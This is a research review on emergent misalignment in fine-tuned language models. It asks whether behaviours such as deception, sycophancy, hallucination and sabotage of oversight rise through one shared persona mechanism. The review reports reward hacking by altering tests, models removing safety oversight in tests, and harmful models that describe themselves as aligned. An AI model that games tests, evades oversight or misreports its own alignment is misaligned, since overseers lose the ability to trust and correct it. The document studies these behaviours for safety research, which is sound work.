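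Later training on good data also lowers the traits together. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. About 120 examples brought the main misalignment score down to 0.1%. All the behaviours in the broader test declined too, though some had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The experiment didn't intervene on any direction, so it doesn't show whether a shared mechanism produced this pattern or the good examples corrected each behaviour separately.

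### Reward hacking and deception

Some traits can shift without changing the usual misalignment score. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated the tests meant to check them, for example by altering the tests. They also studied a version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, as did control models trained not to cheat.

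Three more specific tests gave different results. One checked whether a model confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have. Another gave it a chance to remove safety oversight while making a system more efficient. The last asked about events after its training data ended, to see whether it would make up facts. The cheating GPT-4o did worse than its control on all three, and the cheating o3-mini did worse on the first two.

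The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its control, though less active than in models trained on bad advice, which suggests it might cause the new behaviours. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with this feature, sabotage of oversight and made-up facts increased, but false claims about tools did not. Two other features, one for conversations in which one character deceives another and one for descriptions of crimes, each increased all three behaviours.

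So the feature can't explain by itself why the three behaviours rose together. The study was preliminary and didn't remove any of the features from the cheating model, so it doesn't show which of them fine-tuning had used.

### Separate vectors for separate traits

The last step of the test needs a direction for each trait, which persona vectors can supply. Chen, Arditi and colleagues built them for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and found that the change in a trait after fine-tuning correlates strongly with the model's movement along that trait's vector. This supports using the vectors to measure the traits, but doesn't show that the traits are coupled, since the correlation would appear even if three unrelated mechanisms had moved independently. Their steering experiments do intervene on the model, and the result that matters for coupling is how subtracting the evil vector affects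 sycophancy and hallucination.

Two of the uses that Lambert describes only predict behaviour. Projecting the activations onto a vector just before the model answers predicts how strongly the trait will appear, and projecting training examples onto the vector identifies those likely to shift the trait.

Lambert reports a result from Feng and colleagues that suggests many traits have largely separate directions. Feng's group built ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions used in psychology. Vectors for opposite ends of a dimension had strongly negative cosines (−0.84 for outgoing and solitary), while vectors from different dimensions were close to perpendicular. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors together raised openness by 0.20 points and extraversion by 1.13.

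Perpendicular trait vectors can still have a common cause. In two dimensions, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, but moving one unit along (1, 0) increases the component along each by 0.71. Lambert describes a candidate for such an axis. Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for more than 275 characters and found that these varied mostly by how closely the character resembled the model's usual assistant. Stopping the activations from drifting too far from the assistant end of this axis reduced several kinds of harmful answers in long conversations, such as those that reinforced delusions or encouraged users to isolate themselves. This experiment intervened on drift during a conversation, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning shifts traits along the same axis.

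### One character and eight behaviours

If fine-tuning gave every model the same bad character, the same traits should rise in roughly the same proportions. EMERGE, the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, offers a way to check. It has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. For each fine-tuned model, it leaves out items on the subject of the training data. Scores express a change as a fraction of the room for it to get worse:

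Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

In the invented example, deception would score 20/95, or 0.21, and flattery 10/70, or 0.14. This scaling doesn't affect the mediated share, because each trait's total and indirect effects have the same denominator, which cancels out.

The behaviours did not rise in fixed proportions. These are averages over thirteen harmful datasets for four of the eight models, with the change in general ability in percentage points:

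| Model | Deception | Hallucination | Dangerous content | Sycophancy | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.44 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.13 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | +0.3 |

Ministral's profile looks like that of a thoroughly bad character, although its loss of ability may explain some of this. Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive but hardly changed otherwise. Loss of ability is unlikely to explain the changes in Gemma-4 or in Llama, where all eight behaviours got worse while ability fell by less than two points. The deception scores warrant some caution because the original models already failed between 46% and 70% of the deception items. That left little room for an increase, so Gemma-4's 0.43 corresponds to a rise of only about 13 to 23 points.

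A shared mechanism could affect models differently, producing mainly deception in one and dangerous advice in another. Stronger evidence against a shared mechanism would be two datasets that produce profiles of different shapes in the same model. Domingues and colleagues pooled all 104 combinations of model and dataset, and found that the misalignment rate on the eight standard questions explained 59.5% of the variation in profiles. A better single measure, fitted separately to each model, would probably explain more.

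The standard questions explain 79% of the variation in hostility to humans, but only 43% of the variation in sycophancy and 28% in deception. On average across the models, the standard misalignment rate was zero after training on insecure code, although discrimination rose by 0.18. The average rate was also zero after training on wrong maths, although deception rose by 0.31. Training models to be sycophantic shifted the other behaviours by an average of 0.33, nearly twice the standard rate of 0.17.

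Domingues and colleagues trained matched control models on good answers to the same prompts for twelve of the thirteen datasets. The controls hardly changed, so the bad answers must have caused the shifts. But the experiments changed only the training data, not the activations, so they can't establish whether a direction links the behaviours. Removing a fixed persona direction from the models trained on bad answers and running EMERGE again would test this for eight traits at once.

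### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

A model with one consistent bad character might describe itself as bad. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six harmful datasets. They measured harmful behaviour on 350 questions, and they showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

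Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet harmful behaviour was common in both groups. When each question was scored by the most harmful of ten answers, the first group was harmful on 87 to 93% of questions, and the second on 65% (code), 97% (security) and 92% (legal). This scoring overstates how often a typical answer is harmful in both groups.

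The models also differed in which of their own answers they identified. When shown one of its own very harmful answers next to an alternative, the financial model picked its own 99% of the time, but the insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time. With harmless answers, the insecure-code model picked its own 97% of the time.

Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different datasets produce different variants of the persona, and that some variants behave harmfully without describing themselves as harmful. However, a single deceptive character could also explain the second group, since someone who hides security holes in code might well claim to be trustworthy. The mismatch is also only partial. On a broader self-assessment, the second group scored 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

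In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues found one direction that predicted harmful behaviour and another that predicted self-assessment. The two were nearly perpendicular, which they take as a sign that the model encodes the traits independently. But the directions were nearly perpendicular in every model, including those whose behaviour and self-description had shifted together, so the angle can't explain why the traits shifted together in only some models. The analysis also shows only that activations predict the traits. Ablating the harm direction in the financial model and repeating the self-description test would show whether the model's self-description depends on that direction.

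### Clusters of traits

Researchers who measure many traits across many trained models can also look for groups of traits that shift together. Hunter and colleagues did this with three models, changing one trait at a time by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, prompting or examples. They applied factor analysis to 19 traits. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated scores.

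Three factors accounted for about half of the variation and were similar in all three models. One combined narcissism, power-seeking, appetite for risk and sycophancy. In another, agreeableness and care for the user moved in the opposite direction to punitiveness and spite. The third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. This suggests that sycophancy varies with power-seeking, while harshness towards people is partly separate, so the traits don't fit a single scale from good to bad character.

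However, the finding of three factors depends on combining all the ways of changing a trait. When the analysis used only the runs that fine-tuned a model towards a trait (14 to 18 per model), the data supported one or two factors. Studies of emergent misalignment mostly use fine-tuning, so the case for several mechanisms there is weaker than the full analysis suggests.

The effects were often lopsided. Fine-tuning a model to be honest and humble made it less narcissistic, but fine-tuning for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Across all pairs of traits, the effect of A on B was a poor guide to the effect of B on A under fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.18). This may look like evidence against a shared mechanism, but a single mechanism can produce it. If training on trait A moves the mechanism by c_A, and trait B responds to it with strength a_B, then

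effect of A on B ≈ c_A × a_B

and the effect of B on A is c_B × a_A, which can be quite different. What a single mechanism does imply is that every kind of training shifts the other traits in the same proportions, apart from a common factor that may be negative. A second factor is evidence against that.

Hunter and colleagues have not looked for these three factors in the activations. Only the empathy group reappeared in their earlier comparison, but that comparison used neutral prompts, which may not elicit a trait such as spite. Both the clusters and the comparison are correlational, because the researchers changed traits through training and prompting but did not add or remove any of the directions.

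### Couplings created by training documents

In all of these experiments, the researchers had to guess whether the traits were coupled. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead created couplings on purpose in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then fine-tuned the models on only the first habit and checked for the second.

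Models trained on the documents and then fine-tuned on the first habit showed the second habit in 23 to 93% of answers, across three characters and two models (Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B). Neither step alone produced the second habit in any answer. Because fine-tuning without the documents had no such effect, general damage can't explain the result. The effect was also specific to the first habit, since fine-tuning Qwen on a similar one, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, produced the second habit in at most 10% of answers.

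The couplings could also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers to the relevant questions, although no document mentioned both that style and recommending whisky. Two traits could therefore be coupled in a real model without appearing together in its training data.

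These results support Nadaf's inference account, but they don't show that fine-tuning on insecure code works the same way. The documents described the link between the habits explicitly and repeatedly, and those about one character also stated that anyone who prefers a different animal prefers a different tree. Some of the specificity may come from that kind of wording.

These models are useful for trying out the activation tests because the coupling is known to exist. Hahm and colleagues built a persona vector for the first habit and added it to a model that had been trained on the documents but not fine-tuned further. The second habit appeared in up to 60, 90 and 70% of answers for the three characters, and not at all in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. After they removed any component of the vector along the second habit's direction, the second habit still appeared in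 up to 70, 80 and 60% of answers. These are the highest results from many layers and doses, probably with only ten answers at each setting, so they are a poor guide to the typical size of the effect.

Later layers can link two traits even when the cosine between their directions is zero, so a zero cosine is not evidence that the traits are independent. This makes the perpendicular directions in Weckauff and colleagues' models, and the lack of clusters in Hunter and colleagues' activations, weaker evidence for independence.

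Hahm and colleagues also prevented the second habit by training the model in advance not to show it, which left the first habit intact. Suppressing a trait this way doesn't show how it was linked to the other. They did not try to break the link by ablation. Removing the rubber-duck direction after the final fine-tuning and then scoring both habits would show what mediated share the test gives when the coupling is known to be real.

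## Whether the direction carries over to differently trained models

If different harmful datasets misalign a model through one mechanism that it already contains, the directions extracted from the resulting models should point the same way. Removing one model's direction from another model should also reduce the second model's misalignment. If neither happens, the traits in each model may still be coupled, but through a mechanism that depends on the training data. A direction found in one model would then be of little use for predicting or correcting misalignment in another. This comparison, like transplanting a direction, only works between models that share their pre-training.

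### Agreement among advice-trained models

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that the directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets were similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

Nadaf compared how training had shifted activations in three published versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. After removing a component that any two shifts would share, Nadaf calculated an index of how closely the three shifts agreed. The index was 0.90 overall and between 0.84 and 0.94 in each of 24 layers. It was 0.11 for matched random adapters and would be about 0.014 for unrelated directions.

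Random adapters haven't learned anything, so they are a weak comparison. Hunter and colleagues found cosines of up to 0.84 between fine-tunes on different traits, partly because of a shared drift. Removing the common component should reduce that drift, and doing so hardly changed Nadaf's index. But models trained on good medical, financial and sports advice would show how much of the 0.90 comes from learning to give advice of any kind.

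Training on one topic also affected answers on another. Nadaf measured the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question. Financial training raised this margin by 51 nats on medical questions, and medical training raised it by 11 nats on financial ones. Training on harmless data from four topics raised a similar margin by about 38 nats on a different set of questions, so these figures are hard to interpret without a harmless control. Nadaf notes that no comparable set of good financial advice exists, so a matched control would be difficult to build.

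### Shared attention heads

Models could share a direction but produce it with different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for these parts in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the same three kinds of advice and built a direction for each model from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the original's activations towards the fine-tuned model's direction.

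They ranked 368 heads this way for each model, and three heads appeared in all three top fives. All the top-ranked heads were in six layers, which contain 96 heads in total. If each top five were drawn at random from those 96, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.01.

To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's own top five heads with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top five.

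| Share of answers misaligned | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall in any of the models. Putting back the original model's values fits the definition of mediation better than setting a component to zero does. If the original model's misalignment rate is close to zero, replacing the selected heads undoes about 41% of the shift for medical advice, 75% for financial and 73% for sports. Subtracting the share that the random heads undo, which is slightly negative for financial and sports advice, gives mediated shares of about 27%, 84% and 76%, so the shift in the medical model evidently depends more on something other than the selected heads.

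The transfer test used only the three shared heads. Let S be a model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over a fixed aligned one. Haseeb and Tahir took the heads' outputs from a donor model, put them into a target model, and calculated

recovery = (S with donor outputs − S with original outputs) / (S with the target's own outputs − S with original outputs)

A value of 1 means the donor's heads have as much effect as the target's own. The averages for the six donor–target pairs ranged from 0.59 (medical heads in the financial model) to 1.19 (sports heads in the medical model). So heads trained on one kind of advice can largely substitute for heads trained on another, at least for this preference score.

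The generation and transfer tests used only nine prompts, and recovery on individual prompts varied from 0.02 to 2.73. The medical model wrote all the fixed answers, which may favour its style. A head's output also depends on earlier layers, so the shared heads may only relay a change made there. Using a model trained on good medical advice as a donor would help show whether the recovered effect is specific to bad advice.

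A more basic limit is that Nadaf's comparison and Haseeb and Tahir's used the same three advice datasets, which Turner and colleagues released in 2025. Neither included a model trained on insecure code.

### A different direction from insecure code

Li and colleagues used datasets beyond that group. They extracted misalignment directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on advice, on code, and on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic datasets as programming tasks so that, for example, a function returned the favourite music.

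| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical and medical as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

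The similarity between directions follows the format of the training data more closely than its content. Dangerous medical advice and harmless odd tastes give nearly the same direction when both are written as conversations. The direction from the medical advice is less similar to the one from a version of that advice written as code.

Low cosines can also come from noisy estimates, especially if a code-trained model gives few misaligned answers to average over. Drake and Eberstadt checked for this in their directions, each built from 38 to 177 misaligned answers. Directions from two random halves of the answers agreed almost perfectly (estimated reliability 0.98). Li and colleagues report no such check, but noise alone would be unlikely to make the cosine negative in every layer, as it is in the last row.

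They also tried ablating one model's direction in another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at one layer cut the rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction at the same layer raised it to 15.28%.

The cosine explains why the transfer didn't reduce misalignment. If an activation lies along v, removing another direction u takes away a fraction cos²(u, v) of it. With a cosine of −0.04, that is 0.16%, so the transfer left the medical direction almost intact. By the same formula, removing the financial direction would take away 59% of the medical one, so that transfer should work and would be worth testing.

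The increase to 15.28% needs another explanation. Perhaps the insecure-code direction u overlaps with something that restrains the medical model. Suppose an answer is harmful when h·v − h·u is above 2, and the medical model has h·v = 3 and h·u = 2. The difference is 1, so the answer is harmless, but ablating u raises the difference to 3 and makes the answer harmful. Alternatively, removing any heavily used direction at that layer might weaken the model's good behaviour. Li and colleagues did not ablate a control direction. Ablating one that the model uses as heavily as u would help decide between these explanations.

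Drake and Eberstadt found a similar failure in a different model family. Removing the insecure-code direction from Qwen2.5-32B trained on bad medical advice did not remove its misalignment, although removing the model's own direction roughly halved it. They don't report an increase like the one in Olmo, so that increase may be specific to one model or one layer.

Some interventions do carry over between datasets. Wang and colleagues found that steering against persona features suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o models trained on different data. Those features came from an SAE trained on ordinary text, whereas a direction built from one model's misaligned answers also encodes what that model tends to talk about. A direction may therefore fail to transfer partly because of how researchers built it.

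Nadaf found another hint that code differs from advice by comparing models trained on two topics together with models made by adding the weight changes from separate training on each topic. Joint training on financial and sports advice raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 5.96 nats more than adding the weight changes did, while the two pairs that included code showed no extra increase. But this measure predicts behaviour poorly. When the models wrote their own answers, joint training on code and financial advice produced misalignment 41.0% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single topics.

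### Whitening

A raw cosine can exaggerate how much two directions have in common. Activations vary far more along some directions than along others, often for reasons unrelated to the trait under study. Two directions built from activations may both lean towards these high-variance directions and so look alike. Whitening rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the usual whitened cosine between directions a and b is

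cos_w(a, b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a × bᵀΣ⁻¹b)

For example, let a = (1.15, 1, 0) and b = (1.15, 0, 1). Their raw cosine is 0.57, all of it from the first coordinate. If activations vary 5.6 times as much along that coordinate as along the other two, whitening divides the first coordinate by 5.6. The vectors become (0.21, 1, 0) and (0.21, 0, 1), and their cosine falls to 0.04.

I chose these numbers to match a result from Drake and Eberstadt, whose directions for financial and sports advice had a raw cosine of 0.57 and a whitened cosine of 0.04. They attribute much of the raw overlap to uneven variance of this kind. Their whitened cosines for all four datasets, measured in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, were:

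| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Medical | | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Financial | | | 0.04 |

All six cosines are higher than those with directions unrelated to misalignment. But retraining on insecure code with a new seed gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so directions from different datasets are far less similar than directions from repeated runs on one dataset. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a partly shared subspace in which each dataset has a largely separate direction.

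In another of their comparisons, the persona directions from the base and instruct versions of the model had a raw cosine of about 0.80 and a whitened cosine of about 0.31. The 0.27 for insecure code and medical advice looks less small beside this, since it is almost as high as the whitened cosine between two versions of one persona.

An ablation may still transfer when the whitened cosine is low, because ablation takes place in the original coordinates. With a raw cosine of 0.57, removing the sports direction would remove about 32% of a component along the financial direction. Whether this reduces misalignment depends on what the high-variance part does. Whitening discounts that part only because it varies a lot, so it could still affect behaviour.

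### Can the results be reconciled?

Data format would explain why directions from advice-trained models agree strongly with each other but have low cosines with those from code-trained models. To test the effect of format on behaviour, Li and colleagues rewrote three datasets, turning medical advice and aesthetic preferences into code and insecure code into advice. They report that changing the format reduced misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

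It is not entirely clear which format causes more misalignment. According to the paper's introduction, the advice format does, but one caption can be read as saying that conversion in either direction reduces misalignment. If both conversions did, the rewriting itself might have weakened the data. Conversion may also have changed the content. The original insecure code contains a flaw without remarking on it, while the advice version shown as an example defends the flaw and calls the fix unnecessary fussiness, which makes the bad intent more obvious.

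Format also doesn't explain the whitened cosines. Financial and sports advice share a format but have one of the lowest cosines, while insecure code and medical advice have the highest. Training method doesn't explain this pattern either. Drake and Eberstadt took the code direction from a LoRA model and the other three from fully fine-tuned models, so an effect of training method should have made code the outlier.

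The choice of metric might account for some of the conflict. If a shared format gives the advice directions a common high-variance component, their raw cosines will be high and their whitened cosines low. The two studies would then be measuring different parts of the same directions. Calculating both cosines for every pair in one model would test this. But the metric alone seems unlikely to explain why the cosine between medical advice and insecure code is −0.04 in Olmo and 0.27 in Qwen. The studies also differ in model and training method.

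A partly shared subspace fits the data more easily, perhaps too easily. In its simplest form, each direction is the sum of a common component and a separate part. If dataset i's direction has a cosine of lᵢ with the common component, and the separate parts are perpendicular, the cosine between datasets i and j is lᵢlⱼ. Splitting the four datasets into two pairs and multiplying the two cosines should then give the same product for every split. The products here are 0.27 × 0.04 = 0.011, 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003 and 0.11 × 0.12 = 0.013.

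The products differ, which suggests more than one shared component. But small errors in the weak cosines could explain the difference, and Drake and Eberstadt warn that the order of the weak pairs isn't reliable. The code–medical cosine varied from 0.18 to 0.30 when they changed the training seed for code.

Nadaf's extraction from the original model is also consistent with a shared subspace. An eight-dimensional core captured 89% of the persona subspace for code and 94% of the one for sports. The model may therefore represent a reckless programmer and a reckless coach in much the same way before any bad training, even if training on insecure code later shifts the model in a different direction. The couplings that Hahm and colleagues created show that directions with a cosine near zero can still have linked effects on behaviour.

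### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They tested this with 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They chose only prompts that another model, instructed to be evil, could answer in a clearly harmful way.

For each prompt, the researchers recorded the original model's activations at the last token and measured their distance (one minus the cosine) from the average activation on the training prompts. GPT-5.4 then scored each of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and correlated each bin's distance with its average score.

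Answers tended to be less harmful as prompts got further from the training data, with an average Spearman rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. These figures come from the best layer for each model, but the pattern held across many layers.

Averaging within bins makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. If r is the correlation between individual prompts and each bin holds n of them, the correlation between bins is roughly

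r_bin = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

when the rest of the variation is random. With n = 20, an individual correlation of about −0.22 would be enough to give −0.72, which is the average ordinary (Pearson) correlation that Li and colleagues report. Distance might therefore explain only about 5% of the differences between single prompts, although it would still predict averages well.

Another confounder is how much freedom a prompt allows in the answer. Prompts that allow more, such as requests for advice, lay closer to the three advice datasets and may also give a model more room to be harmful. Li and colleagues found no strong link of this kind for insecure code, so the four code-trained models provide the cleanest evidence. But ordinary chat prompts include requests for code, which probably lie closest to the insecure-code data. If the models answered these with insecure code and the judge scored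 it as harmful, part of the correlation would come from the task they were trained on rather than from harmful behavior spreading to other tasks.

The result also depends on the metric. The correlation for Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code changed sign with straight-line distance instead of one minus the cosine. Li and colleagues attribute this to large differences in the length of Gemma's activations, which dominate straight-line distance and happen to correlate with more harmful answers.

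Distance also failed to predict the effect of changing a prompt without changing its meaning. Adding random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions changed the average harmfulness score by 51 to 74 points within a question, depending on the model. Distance correlated with these changes at between −0.12 and −0.06, while a direction fitted to predict each model's harmfulness on the Chatbot Arena prompts correlated at 0.53 to 0.75. That direction had the advantage of being fitted to the same model's scores, but the result shows that position along a particular direction carries information that distance misses.

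### Does distance rule out an evil persona?

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a general evil persona should be harmful on any topic. To see how such a persona behaves, they gave the original models either a system prompt telling them to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. They measured the correlation between distance and harm on 2,000 unfiltered prompts and compared it with the correlation in models trained on insecure code.

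| Model | Trained on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |

They conclude that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from adopting a persona. The averages support this, but Olmo and Gemma gave opposite results for the evil prompt, which averaging obscures. In Olmo, the prompted persona shows the same relationship with distance as fine-tuning does, so that relationship alone can't rule out a persona.

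The methods also differ in strength. The evil prompt gave an average harmfulness score of 49.9, compared with 27.7 for fine-tuning. The prompt is also present in full on every question, whereas fine-tuning might bring out a persona more strongly in familiar contexts. If the component along a persona direction v is larger on prompts near the training data, harm will decline with distance from that data even if one direction causes all of it. A fairer comparison would use a milder prompt that produces the same average harm as fine-tuning.

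So the result is good evidence against a persona that takes over equally on every prompt, but not against one whose strength varies with context. Distance may predict which questions a code-trained model will answer badly, but it doesn't explain why learning to write insecure code should lead to advice about hitmen instead of, say, more mistakes.

### Distance between the task and the persona

Drake and Eberstadt use distance differently, to mean how far a training task lies from broadly misaligned behaviour in the model's representations. They suggest that bad medical advice is close, so fitting it makes a model broadly misaligned under any training method. Insecure code is further away in Qwen2.5-32B. They suggest that a small LoRA add-on has too little capacity to learn it separately and so relies on the persona, while full fine-tuning can learn the code without the persona. Consistent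 with this, misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3% as they raised the LoRA rank from 1 to 64.

Their direct measurement of this distance barely separated medical advice from code. As a substitute, they measured how much moving along the persona direction changed the training error of each fully fine-tuned model:

| Training data | Effect on training error | Misaligned answers | Rated harmfulness of the data |
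|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% | 38.1 |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% | 66.1 |
| Risky finance | 0.130 | 13.9% | 53.1 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% | 48.0 |

Ranking the four datasets by the effect on training error gives the same order as ranking them by misalignment, while ranking them by how obviously harmful the data is does not. But the orders would match by chance one time in 24, and each result comes from a single training seed. The researchers also measured the effect after training, so a stronger effect could be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause.

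Full fine-tuning on insecure code does make GPT-4o misaligned, which seems to contradict the account. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that code lies closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure the distance in GPT-4o. If researchers have to infer the distance from whether the model becomes misaligned, the account fits either outcome.
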